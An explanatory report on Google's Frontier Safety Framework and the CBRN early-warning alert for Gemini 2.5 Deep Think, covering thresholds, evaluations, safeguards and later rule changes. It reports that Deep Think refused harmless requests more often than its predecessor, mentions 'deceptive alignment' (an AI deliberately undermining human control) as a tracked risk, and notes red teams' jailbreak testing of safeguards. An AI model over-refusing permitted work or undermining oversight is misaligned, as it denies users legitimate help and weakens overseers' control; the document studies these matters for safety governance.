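# Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's CBRN early-warning alert and the debate over AI labs' risk thresholds

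## How Google's danger thresholds and early-warning alerts work

On 1 August 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its Gemini AI model that tests several hypotheses in parallel before it answers. The accompanying safety disclosure, *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), reported that the model had reached an early-warning alert for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google could not rule out that the model had also crossed the danger threshold that the alert warns of, and released it with extra safeguards.

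The alert and the threshold are both part of the Frontier Safety Framework, the rules that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses to test its strongest models for severe risks and decide how to respond. The Framework is company policy rather than law, so Google writes it, applies it and can revise it. Google DeepMind released the first edition, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), in May 2024 as a pilot that it hoped to have working by early 2025. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), dated 4 February 2025, covered Deep Think. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the next version on 22 September, seven weeks after Deep Think's release.

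Version 2.0 covers four kinds of risk: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, the runaway acceleration of AI research, and "deceptive alignment", in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Google follows one procedure for the first three, which concern people misusing a model. It starts with a threat model and, if the AI model proves dangerous enough, ends with an internal council deciding whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

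### The danger threshold

A threat model describes how somebody could use an AI model to do severe harm. Google's staff identify the main foreseeable paths to such harm and work out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to make them possible. Those abilities define the Critical Capability Level (CCL), at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

A critical capability level (CCL) describes what a model can do without safeguards. Google can still release a model that has reached a CCL if the filters and monitoring around it are strong enough.

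A developer could instead set a limit on risk itself, defined as the likelihood of a given amount of harm. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes this option as more direct but hard to apply reliably, because nobody can estimate future risks with much confidence. Capabilities are easier to test, but the tests don't directly measure harm. Google acknowledges this limitation, saying that it chose its CCLs to be conservative and that how far they translate into real-world harm is unclear.

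Google's threat modelling for weapons focuses on bottlenecks, the steps in an attack that are both highly complex and crucial to its success. Experts inside and outside the company identify these steps and then assess whether a model could enable someone to complete them. Google does not publish the details, saying they could help an attacker.

Version 2.0 has a single CCL for this area, CBRN Uplift Level 1. "Uplift" is the ability a model gives a person beyond what they could do without it. A model reaches the level if it can "significantly assist" a "low-resourced actor" with "dual-use scientific protocols" in a way that substantially increases that actor's ability to cause a "mass casualty event". Applying each of these phrases requires considerable judgement.

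A **low-resourced actor** most naturally means a person or small group without the money, equipment and trained staff of a state weapons programme, though Google sets no figure. Version 1.0 sorted people by expertise instead, with one threshold for helping non-experts develop known biological threats and another for helping experts, with a PhD or more, develop new ones. Version 2.0 replaced both with a single level that covers all four weapon types and has no separate threshold for expert users. That put Google close to the rest of the industry, which the Frontier Model Forum sees converging on "non-expert uplift", meaning help that meaningfully cuts the expertise, resources or time that low-skill attackers would need.

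**Significantly assist.** Dual-use protocols are laboratory procedures that serve ordinary research and weapons work alike. How much help with them is "significant", Google does not quantify, although it does put numbers on some of its other thresholds. The corresponding cyber level requires a cut in an attacker's costs of "an order of magnitude or more", and the one for AI research gives a doubling of the pace of progress as its example. What version 2.0 does fix is the baseline. The comparison is with a person who uses no generative AI at all, so a model earns no discount for help that other chatbots already give. (For the cyber level, Google compares with the AI tools of 2024.)

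Google doesn't specify a death toll for a **mass casualty event**. Its one example of how such an event could happen is a self-replicating agent, which in practice means a pathogen that spreads from person to person, so Google is clearly worried about something much larger than a single poisoning.

Google had earlier applied the same definition to the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the model family that includes Deep Think, found that 2.5 Pro could lower barriers at several stages of an attack and offered some uplift over searching the open web. But the model did not yet "consistently or completely" get a user through the key bottlenecks, and Google concluded that it had not reached the CCL. The words "consistently or completely" are not in the definition. They are Google's interpretation of it, and a demanding one, since a model could be a real help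 at some bottlenecks and still fall below the threshold.

### The alert

Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations, which are meant to show how close a model is to a CCL, and sets an alert threshold for them. A result at or above that threshold signals that a CCL may be reached before the next round of testing. Google says it intends to test its most powerful models regularly, along with any model that may represent an exceptional jump over earlier ones. To avoid underestimating a model, testers try to give it the kinds of tools and supporting software that users are likely to build around it.

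Google tests for CBRN risk in two main ways. Multiple-choice questions test knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack, so a low score is reassuring but a high score is only weak evidence of danger. Open-ended questions cover individual steps of an attack, and specialists judge how accurate, complete and usable the answers are. Google's staff ran the open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and relied on outside testers for chemistry. The CBRN alert therefore depends on human judgment as well as scores.

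Google writes in the technical report that the alert thresholds are "significantly below" the CCLs. The gap is meant to ensure that if a model stays below the alert threshold, neither it nor its successors will reach the CCL before Google tests again. This works only if abilities grow fairly smoothly between tests. A model that jumped from below the alert threshold to above the CCL in one step would defeat the scheme, and the provision for testing exceptional jumps is meant to catch such cases.

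Early warning also depends on how often Google tests its models. In version 1.0, Google aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training computation adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 2.0 has no such figures. In it, Google says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if models improve too quickly for the safety margin.

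A result below the alert threshold is evidence that the model is still some way from the CCL, but a result above it does not mean that the model has reached the CCL. Press coverage of Deep Think blurred this distinction. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that the model had "crossed a critical threshold" in some areas and that it "may" have reached the alert. Google's position was that the model had reached the alert threshold and might have reached the CCL.

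Gemini 2.5 Pro had already triggered an alert for Cyber Uplift Level 1, the CCL for significant help with high-impact cyberattacks, although Google judged that it had not reached that level. Google tested the model on 48 hacking challenges from an outside vendor, covering reconnaissance, building tools, using tools, and staying hidden. The model solved 7 of the 8 easy challenges, 14 of the 28 medium ones, and 6 of the 12 hard ones, which Google rates at the level of an experienced security professional. The scoring was generous, since one success in 30 to 50 attempts counted as a solution.

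Google decided that this was strong enough for the alert but not for the CCL, because the model still struggled with many of the hard challenges, which were the most like real attacks. It thought a revised model might reach the CCL within months. It responded by testing cyber abilities more often and speeding up work on safeguards. The alert did not stop the release, and version 2.0 did not require it to. The technical report gives the model's scores but not the score that triggers the alert, so outsiders can't check where Google set the threshold.

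### What each trigger obliges Google to do

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google commits to assessing how close the model is to the CCL and what risk it poses, with internal and external experts "as needed", and to drawing up a response plan based on that assessment. A corporate body must then approve the plan. Version 2.0 names three candidates, all internal: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The plan can vary in extent, and for a model still far from the CCL it may contain little more than extra testing.

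Google's duties become firmer once a model reaches the CCL. It must build safeguards against the misuse in question, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, detecting and filtering those requests, and responding to abuse. It must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the safeguards reduce the risk to an appropriate level. Google may release the model generally only after a governance body finds the safety case adequate. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced version 2.0, repeats that condition without qualification. After release, Google is to keep testing the safeguards and updating the safety case.

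The condition applies only to "general availability," which means public release for production use without significant restrictions on who may use the model or for what. It would not cover a release to a restricted group of users.

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can strip out the safeguards and run it freely. Alongside the safety case, Google therefore also recommends security against theft. For CBRN Uplift Level 1, this should be broadly in line with Security Level 2 on a five-step scale from RAND (2024), a US research organisation. A system at that level can probably stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, but it is not designed to stop insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks at this level, or determined operations by states.

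Google stops at Level 2 because low-resourced actors are unlikely to be able to steal the weights themselves. But these actors could still get the weights if a more capable thief stole and published them. Google acknowledges in the same passage that a leak could be highly damaging.

Version 2.0 calls for a safety case for models "reaching a CCL", but has no separate rule for a model that has triggered the alert while its distance from the CCL is still in dispute. Google can treat such a model as below the CCL until shown otherwise, or as having reached it. It treated Deep Think as having reached the CCL and described this as precautionary.

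### Holding back a model, and telling governments

What if the safeguards are not ready? Here the two versions of the Framework differ.

Under version 1.0, if a model reached the early-warning mark before suitable safeguards existed, Google DeepMind "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add other protocols, such as more precise tests for the CCL in question. A pause was therefore not mandatory, but either option had to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security and that the company deployed no model with critical capabilities without appropriate safeguards.

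Version 2.0 is looser and makes a pause one option among others. If Google judges that readily available safeguards may not be enough for a model that has set off an alert, the response plan "may involve" a pause until adequate ones can be applied. Version 2.0 also drops the sentence about what the pause or its substitute had to ensure.

Google loosened its commitment at the alert but tightened it at the CCL. Version 1.0 set out four levels of deployment safeguards and required a safety case only in the stricter ones, and Google had not yet decided which level each CCL required. Version 2.0 extended the safety case requirement to every misuse CCL. The judgement of whether a model has actually reached the CCL therefore matters much more than before.

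Google calls the Framework exploratory and says its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations in the field adopt similar ones. It argues that some safeguards do society little good if a competitor offers the same capability without them. The argument has some force, but it also gives Google a stated reason to depart from its own rules.

Google's commitment to inform governments is narrower still. In 2024 Google DeepMind said it was exploring policies for alerting relevant outside bodies when, for example, a model met the evaluation thresholds that trigger an early-warning alert. Under version 2.0, Google instead had to conclude that a model had reached a CCL and posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The company then "aims" to share information with the appropriate authorities if doing so will help the development of safe AI. This information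 may include the model's characteristics, test results and safeguard plans, subject to confidentiality.

The word "unmitigated" greatly narrows Google's commitment to inform governments. If Google's council has accepted a safety case, Google has judged the risk mitigated, and the condition is not met. The commitment therefore applies mainly to models that Google has not put on general release, or to cases where the safeguards later prove inadequate. An alert alone, like the one Deep Think set off, did not commit Google to telling any government.

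## What Google found in Deep Think and how it responded

Google announced Deep Think in May 2025 at I/O, its annual developer conference. It then ran more safety checks and gave the model to a small group of trusted testers, according to Android Central's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is finally heading to Google AI Ultra users*. On 1 August it opened Deep Think to subscribers of Google AI Ultra, a $250-a-month plan, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025).

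Google published the model card the same day, so outsiders could read its findings from the start. Its safety report for the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro had come late. Later that August, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its safety commitments with that earlier release.

### Why Google ran the full tests

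The Framework calls for tests on any model that may be an exceptional jump over earlier ones. Google put Deep Think in that category because of "exceptional differences" from the 2.5 Pro models it had already tested. Google does not list those differences, but the ordinary benchmark results in the same card indicate their size. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge across many fields, Deep Think scored 34.8% and 2.5 Pro scored 21.6%. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, Deep Think scored 60.7%, enough for a bronze medal, while 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, too low for any medal.

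None of these benchmarks involves weapons, but a model that reasons better in general may also be better at planning and at solving practical problems in a laboratory. Google later cited the model's general capabilities as one of its main reasons for the CBRN alert.

Google ran its capability tests without the safeguards it later added. The results therefore describe what Deep Think could do, not what a subscriber could get out of it, which suits a threshold that concerns unprotected models. Google tested a preliminary version with a slightly different thinking prompt and different settings for handling long answers, and says it does not believe these differences meaningfully affected its assessment.

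### The evidence on weapons

Google's multiple-choice results came from three outside benchmarks:

- an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio;
- three parts of LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge, covering laboratory protocols, molecular cloning and genetic sequences;
- the biology and chemistry questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which test knowledge related to such weapons.

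Google ran each benchmark 100 times, shuffling the answer choices, and reported the average share of correct answers. This evens out random variation and any tendency to favour answers in certain positions. Deep Think beat the best earlier Gemini model on every benchmark.

That result is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most published multiple-choice benchmarks in this area had rapidly saturated, with AI systems scoring close to perfect and well above human experts. Epoch's comparison includes LAB-Bench's protocol and cloning questions and WMDP's biology questions. Once most strong models score near the top, a test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from one that is only knowledgeable.

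Epoch treats the Virology Capabilities Test as an exception because scores could still improve. But Stein-Perlman pointed out in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) that frontier models were already outperforming almost all expert virologists on questions in the experts' own specialities. A high score from Deep Think was therefore to be expected.

The open-ended questions were more informative. They ranged from questions a non-expert might ask to ones only someone with a PhD and many years of experience could answer, and covered different types of attacker, equipment and intended harm. Specialists compared Deep Think's answers with earlier models' answers to the same prompts. Google reports that Deep Think's were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate, and that some were "potentially actionable". But the model did not "consistently or completely"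 enable progress through all the key bottlenecks.

Google had used the same words about Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that that model had not reached the CCL. If Google had based its decision on the open-ended questions, it could have concluded the same about Deep Think.

The open-ended questions did not cover chemical weapons, so Google's regular evidence there was thinner.

#### The expert red team

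For Deep Think, Google added an exercise in which eight internal and seven external experts red-teamed the model, probing it as an attacker might. They worked on specific scenarios and considered everything a low-resourced actor would need to carry out an attack. Google chose the scenarios using early signals from its regular tests, so the experts were presumably looking where the model already seemed strongest. That is sensible for a warning system, but their findings may therefore not be typical of the model's abilities across all weapons.

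Google then surveyed the experts on how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model's help, and how much time the attacker would save. They estimated that Deep Think gave "substantial uplift" in some parts of an attack compared with searching the web. They gave varying estimates of how likely an attack was to succeed without the model.

According to Google, this assessment and the model's general capabilities were the main reasons for the alert. No benchmark score triggered it. The CBRN alert threshold was in practice a judgement, and other people could have assessed the same answers differently.

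Uplift in some parts of an attack is also hard to translate into uplift in the attack as a whole. Suppose an attack has two independent steps that must both succeed, and an attacker has a 20% chance of managing one and a 1% chance of managing the other (these numbers are invented). The overall chance of success is 0.2%. If a model raises the 20% to 80%, the overall chance becomes 0.8%, so the attacker is four times as likely to succeed but still almost certain to fail. Whether that is a "substantial increase" in the ability to cause a mass casualty event depends partly on the starting chance, and the experts' estimates of that chance varied.

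Google could have tried to measure uplift directly, with a trial in which some people have the model and others do not. It describes no such trial in the Deep Think card, and Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July 2025 comparison of seven AI companies, lists none by Google DeepMind. The only one it lists is by Anthropic, which gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, while another also had Anthropic's Claude model with its safeguards removed. Groups that small provide limited evidence, and writing a plan doesn't show that someone could carry it out. Still, a trial of this kind tests what people manage to do, whereas Google's survey collected opinions about what they might manage.

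#### Outside testing

Google also gave the model to specialist groups that design their own tests. Their work was unfinished at launch, and Google published only interim results. The testers found specific and sometimes actionable technical ability, along with better planning than before. They also found inconsistencies and errors that only an expert would notice.

This last finding matters a great deal because the threshold concerns people with few resources. A novice may fail by following a wrong step that an expert could spot and correct, or may not know which of two conflicting answers to trust. Outside testers had similarly found that earlier Gemini models could not turn knowledge into complete, error-free instructions.

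The testers' interim findings and the red team's estimates therefore support somewhat different conclusions. Both could be right, since a model can help greatly with some steps of an attack but be unreliable over the whole of it. Google stressed that such an attack is difficult and prone to failure, and that it requires specialised skills and restricted tools and materials.

### Reaching the alert and not ruling out the CCL

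Google said Deep Think had reached the alert threshold because it had enough technical knowledge in "certain CBRN scenarios and stages". In the card's safeguards section, Google also said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached CBRN Uplift Level 1 itself.

"Cannot rule out" is a stronger claim than saying a model reached an alert, because a model can reach an alert and still be well short of the CCL. In cybersecurity, Deep Think met the alert for Uplift Level 1, as 2.5 Pro had, but Google wrote "CCL not reached" because the model still struggled with the hardest challenges and solved only 4 of 12. In the same column for CBRN, Google wrote that it needed more evaluation.

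Google said it "cannot rule out" that Deep Think had reached the critical capability level (CCL), which is a much weaker claim than saying the model "has reached" it. The claim depends on Google's evidence as much as on the model, and a developer with better tests might be able to rule out the CCL for the same model. Google didn't say how likely it thought it was that Deep Think had reached the CCL. It also gave no date for its final assessment, which it said required further study.

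Google took the possibility that Deep Think had reached a critical capability level (CCL) seriously enough to write a safety case for it. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires a safety case only for a model that has reached a CCL. In it, Google drew on the results of red-teaming its safeguards to argue that they addressed the risks its experts had identified.

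Google wrote the safety case, and an internal body, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, reviewed it before launch. Google does not say outright that the council found the case adequate, which is the test in version 2.0 for a model at the CCL. But the council also makes the release decisions, and the release went ahead.

### The safeguards

Google defends its safeguards by arguing that building a CBRN weapon is complex and takes a long time, so an attacker who relied on Deep Think for substantial progress would have to use it repeatedly. Each exchange gives Google another chance to refuse the request or notice a pattern, and all of the main safeguards make use of this.

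**Blocking dangerous answers.** Google uses safeguards in the model and in the system around it to stop Deep Think from giving material help with an attack. It says it can update them quickly when it discovers a new type of misuse.

**Rate limits.** Subscribers had a fixed number of prompts a day. Google says that the limits, combined with the blocking, make it substantially harder to extract harmful information. The limits also slow down anyone who keeps rewording a question to get past the blocking.

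Google monitors usage with an automated system that flags possible misuse. People, including CBRN specialists, then review the flagged prompts and answers. The monitoring runs offline, which allows slower and more powerful analysis than a filter that must act while the user waits. It can't stop the answer under review, but it can help Google catch the user afterwards and improve the live safeguards.

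**Account enforcement.** After human review, Google may disable the accounts of people responsible for "egregious" misuse.

**Attacks on the safeguards.** Red teams keep trying to get past the protections with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions. They try jailbreaks that work on a single request and universal ones that work on many.

Google's argument is weakest for an attacker who needs little help. Someone stuck at one bottleneck may need only a few good answers, and the red team had found that the model's uplift was concentrated in some parts of an attack. Rate limits hardly matter for that person and monitoring may come too late, so the blocking has to work almost every time.

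Google said its security against theft of the model was already in line with Security Level 2 on RAND's scale, the level that version 2.0 recommends for this CCL. Stein-Perlman, who rates AI companies' safety work at AI Lab Watch, found that claim entirely credible but argued for Level 3, because criminals could steal a model's weights and then publish them.

Deep Think refused harmless requests more often than 2.5 Pro did. Google listed this as the model's main content-safety limitation but did not say whether the CBRN safeguards contributed to it.

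### What Google left out

The card tells readers what kinds of evidence and safeguards Google had, and much less about what they amounted to.

| Left out | What Google published instead | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|
| The threat models | They centre on the bottlenecks facing a low-resourced actor | To prevent misuse |
| The type of weapon behind the alert | "Certain CBRN scenarios and stages" | None given |
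| The experts' numerical estimates | "Substantial uplift" in some parts of an attack | None given |
| The names of the outside testers | They are specialist independent groups | None given |
| Test results for the safeguards | Red teams test them continually | None given |
| The safety case | It exists, and the council reviewed it | None given |

Google's reason for withholding the threat models is good, since a list of the hardest steps in an attack, with notes on where an AI model helps, would be useful to attackers. The same reason might apply to the type of weapon, which Stein-Perlman suspected was mostly biological. It applies less clearly to the rest, since neither the average of the experts' estimates nor the share of jailbreak attempts that the safeguards stopped contains instructions.

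The missing test results matter most because Google's case for releasing the model rested on the safeguards. Once a company can't rule out that a model is dangerous, it can no longer defend the release by pointing to what the model is unable to do. Stein-Perlman complained that Google had given "almost no information about its safeguards". It had not even specified that it blocked bad outputs with classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for harmful content. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence for their own safeguards, though not full safety cases.

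Google has since adopted a fuller format. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published fourteen months later, has separate sections on CBRN threat modelling, the CCL assessment and independent external testing.

### The launch announcement and the press

Google announced Deep Think on 1 August in *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, which is mainly about mathematics, coding and design. The announcement's short passage on safety mentions neither the alert nor CBRN weapons. Google wrote that it was taking "a deeper look" at the risks of more complex models, including through "planned mitigations for critical capability levels", and referred readers to the model card for details.

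That passage contains nothing false, but a reader who did not know Google's terminology could not have learned from it that the company was unable to rule out the model giving a dangerous level of help with weapons of mass destruction. The announcement was more direct about the model's tendency to refuse harmless requests.

Some early coverage had the same gap. In its safety passage, Tom's Guide's *Google’s new Deep Think feature is here* followed the announcement closely and reported that Google was working on mitigations as its models advanced. Willison consulted the model card, but he highlighted the model's input and output limits, training and knowledge cutoff.

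The Decoder reported the alert, but took it to mean that Deep Think might know enough to greatly help people with few resources build weapons of mass destruction. That is close to the definition of the CCL, which Google had not found that the model met. Google had found only that the model had enough knowledge in certain scenarios and stages to set off an early warning.

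## How the alert was closed and the threshold rewritten

Google closed the alert in November 2025, when it reported that Deep Think had not reached CBRN Uplift Level 1. It had redefined that CCL in version 3.0 of the Framework, published on 22 September, after the alert of 1 August.

Google DeepMind published the finding on Deep Think in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which is mainly about Google's next flagship model. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CCL either and, under the new version of the Framework, had not reached the alert threshold.

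### What Google disclosed about Deep Think

Google said in one sentence that it could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL, but that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". It did not describe the analysis or say whether the outside testers, whose work was unfinished at launch, had found anything more.

Google does not appear to have published the analysis anywhere else. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's web page for frontier safety reports still listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report.

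Google also did not say which definition it had used. If it used the old one, it settled the question it had left open in August with further evidence. If it used the new one, it answered a different question, and Deep Think might still meet the old threshold. The wording is weak evidence for the old definition, because Google uses the phrase "under the updated FSF" only in the next sentence, which is about Gemini 3 Pro.

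Google DeepMind did clear up one gap in its procedure. It now said that when a model's distance from the CCL is in dispute, it designates the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly, roughly as it had done with Deep Think.

### The old and new definitions

| | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | A "low-resourced actor" | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
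| What the help is | The model can "significantly assist" with dual-use scientific protocols | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
| What must follow from it | A substantial increase in the actor's ability to cause a "mass casualty event" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Point of comparison | No generative AI | No generative AI |
| Recommended security | Level 2 | Level 2 |

Some of the changes make the level easier to reach. It now counts help to a trained and moderately funded group, which a model might provide even if it is useless to a novice. The new wording also drops "significantly".

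Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. To apply this requirement, Google must now estimate how often people would attempt an attack and how many would die if one succeeded, as well as what the model can do. The reference scenarios it uses for these estimates are not public.

An invented example shows how much the expected number of deaths depends on the estimates. Suppose that 50 groups a year attempt a biological attack, and that a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The model adds 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005 expected successes a year, or one every 200 years. That comes to 5 expected deaths a year if a successful attack kills 1,000 people, and 5,000 if it kills a million.

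In both cases, the model doubles attackers' chance of success. Under the old definition, Google would have asked whether a doubling was a substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass casualty event, and the answer would have been the same for both cases, whereas under the new definition it might differ. The number of attempts matters just as much, since both death tolls would fall by 90% with 5 groups a year instead of 50.

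Google has not said how many expected deaths would be "severe". It's also unclear whether the added expected harm must be severe, or only the attacks that the added risk comes from. On the second reading, even the 5 deaths a year could count.

A good argument for the change is that people care about ability because of the harm it might lead to. A lab that bases its threshold on ability alone can end up treating a doubling of a negligible risk as an emergency. But risk is hard to estimate, as the Frontier Model Forum had warned. Google DeepMind built its estimates from published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement, and calls them "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". It argues that they can still indicate the rough size of a harm and help it decide which scenarios to prioritise.

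In version 3.0, Google DeepMind also loosened its rules for what follows an alert. The passage on response plans no longer mentions approval by a corporate body or a possible pause.

If a model reaches the CCL, version 3.0 lets Google consider rival models when deciding whether the release is safe enough. Google DeepMind reasons that a release adds little risk if another company already offers a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards. Rival models do not affect whether a model has reached the CCL.

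### The evidence on Gemini 3 Pro

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro with much the same mix of methods it had used on Deep Think. The model improved significantly on LAB-Bench, the test of practical biology knowledge, and Google DeepMind singled out its gain over Deep Think on the molecular cloning questions. It showed no statistically significant change on the Virology Capabilities Test.

The experts found that the model's answers to open-ended questions were generally accurate but contained little that wasn't already on the web and lacked the detail a low- or medium-resourced attacker would need. Where the model did help, it mostly saved time.

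Google's red team compared the model's help at each stage of its attack scenarios with a short summary of what an internet search would yield. The team found "minimal uplift" for all four weapon types. The nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable, but they too offered little that wasn't already on the web.

Outside testers reached similar conclusions on chemical and biological weapons. They found that the model might save technically trained users time, but that people with less training got minimal and sometimes negative value from it. For radiological and nuclear weapons, the testers rated the potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades, and judged the answers too incomplete to give significant uplift.

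Time savings had counted for more in August, when they were part of the expert assessment behind the alert. In November Google found time savings again but decided that they were not enough to add expected harm at severe scale. A model that saves an attacker several weeks has given some uplift, but under the new definition the deciding question was whether it had added severe expected harm.

#### The wet-lab trial

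Google also drew on a randomised trial in a real laboratory, a kind of evidence it had not cited for Deep Think. Panoplia Laboratories had run the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum had coordinated it and provided part of the funding. Novices worked on tasks from a biological threat scenario, some with AI models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and others with only the internet. A trial like this can test tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that written answers do not easily convey.

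Google DeepMind called the preliminary results a useful signal but published no figures. It said only that its evidence as a whole, including the trial, did not show that Gemini 3 Pro would give attackers enough help to meet the definition.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, probably reports the full results. Google did not name a paper, but the design matches the one it described, in which novices were randomly assigned to do physical laboratory work with AI or with only the internet. Among the 153 participants, 5.2% of those with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical single task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

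If the two groups were about equal in size, those completion rates amount to roughly four people in one group and five in the other. Those numbers are too small to show a doubling or rule one out. The estimate for single tasks is more informative. It suggests that a fivefold or tenfold improvement is very unlikely, but it is consistent with AI slightly lowering the success rate or more than doubling it. In the invented example above, a doubling separated the two risk levels and added either 5 deaths a year or 5,000.

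The trial is therefore decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about Gemini 3 Pro, which nobody in the trial used, or about the medium-resourced groups that Google's definition now includes. Those groups may include people with laboratory training, the kind of users for whom Google's outside testers saw a benefit.

### Whether Google moved the threshold to silence the alarm

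Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, criticised the order of events in *Gemini 3*, his review of the safety report. A Gemini 2.5 model had reached an alert, Google had then recalibrated its measure, and the next model did not reach the alert. Mowshowitz presented this partly as Gemini 3's reading of the report, in which Google's decision was described as "scientifically defensible but structurally risky", and he agreed with the gist.

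Mowshowitz worried most about the reliance on tacit knowledge. If a model is safe because it can't supply hands-on skill, Google needs a way to notice when that stops being true. He thought Google had no good plan for this and was assuming the skill would appear gradually and show up in its tests. He also objected that Google cited the wet-lab trial without sharing any results. But he did not think Gemini 3 posed a frontier safety problem.

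Google had already given its reasons. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced version 3.0, said Google had "sharpened" its CCL definitions to identify the threats that call for the strictest governance. It did not mention Deep Think's alert. In November, Google DeepMind described the new Framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", whereas the old approach had focused mainly on ability in isolation.

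The rewriting was part of a general redesign and did not prevent every alert, which is some evidence against the suspicion that Google rewrote the rules to get rid of an inconvenient result. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind gave the cyber CCL the same expected-harm wording and dropped the requirement of a tenfold cut in an attacker's costs. Gemini 3 Pro still reached the cyber alert threshold.

But for cyber, Google published the kind of test scores that are missing for CBRN. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard hacking challenges in Google's existing set, up from 6 for Gemini 2.5 models. Google had meanwhile built a harder set that simulates whole attacks, and the model solved none of its 13 challenges. Mowshowitz was unimpressed that Google appealed to a new test it wasn't showing anyone, but readers can still compare the model's scores on both sets.

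For CBRN, Google published no such comparison. Its experts found that Deep Think gave "substantial uplift" over a web search in some parts of an attack. A few months later, they found that Gemini 3 Pro, which did better on LAB-Bench, gave "minimal uplift" over a web search. There could be innocent reasons for this. Deep Think uses more computation for each answer, and the scenarios or the experts may have changed. Google's case for the new measure is reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the change in the result came from the models and how much from the measure. Google could largely settle this by publishing its verdict on both models under both definitions.

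Users would have noticed little change, because Google kept CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, including filters on incoming requests and training against harmful answers. But the Framework no longer required Google to write a safety case for those safeguards.

### Version 3.1 and movable alerts

Google revised the Framework again on 17 April 2026. The main addition in version 3.1 is the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), a lower threshold for harm that is "significant but not severe". A model reaches Google DeepMind's TCL for CBRN if it gives low- to medium-resourced actors uplift that creates a material risk of attacks causing that level of harm.

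Unlike an alert, a TCL requires Google to apply safeguards and assess the remaining risk once a model reaches it, and an internal body must find that risk acceptable before a general release. Only a CCL requires a safety case as well. If the expected-harm wording raised the bar for the CCL, the TCL restores some of the lost coverage, because a model can now face formal requirements without a finding that it adds severe harm.

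Google also raised its recommended security for the CBRN level from Level 2 to a new "Level 2+". The extra measures address insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups, and include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock response to incidents. The change partly addresses Level 2's gap in protection against insiders and Stein-Perlman's worry about theft by criminals.

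A less prominent change affects the alerts. Under version 3.0, if a model reached an alert but was still quite distant from the CCL, the response plan could consist of additional testing. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind replaced that example with one in which the plan "may include updating the alert threshold" if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still distant from the CCL.

The clause is sensible because once one model passes an alert that Google set too low, every stronger model will pass it too, and the alert is no longer informative. Google could already adjust an alert when progress was too fast, which would normally mean lowering the threshold to get an earlier warning. The new clause lets it adjust an alert that was set too low, which would naturally mean raising the threshold. Google makes that decision itself, and version 3.1 doesn't require it to announce the change.

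The safety margin may also have shrunk. In its technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google described its alert thresholds as "significantly below" the CCLs. In the glossary to version 3.1, Google DeepMind describes them as "marginally earlier". The new wording could be loose drafting, but an alert set just below the CCL leaves much less time to prepare than one set well below it.

A researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reviewed the update in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and considered it an improvement overall. The researcher welcomed the TCLs because earlier versions had tied most safeguards to severe harm, and thought other companies should consider something similar. The researcher also praised the clearer account of how Google manages risk and the stronger security standard, which came amid growing concern about insiders.

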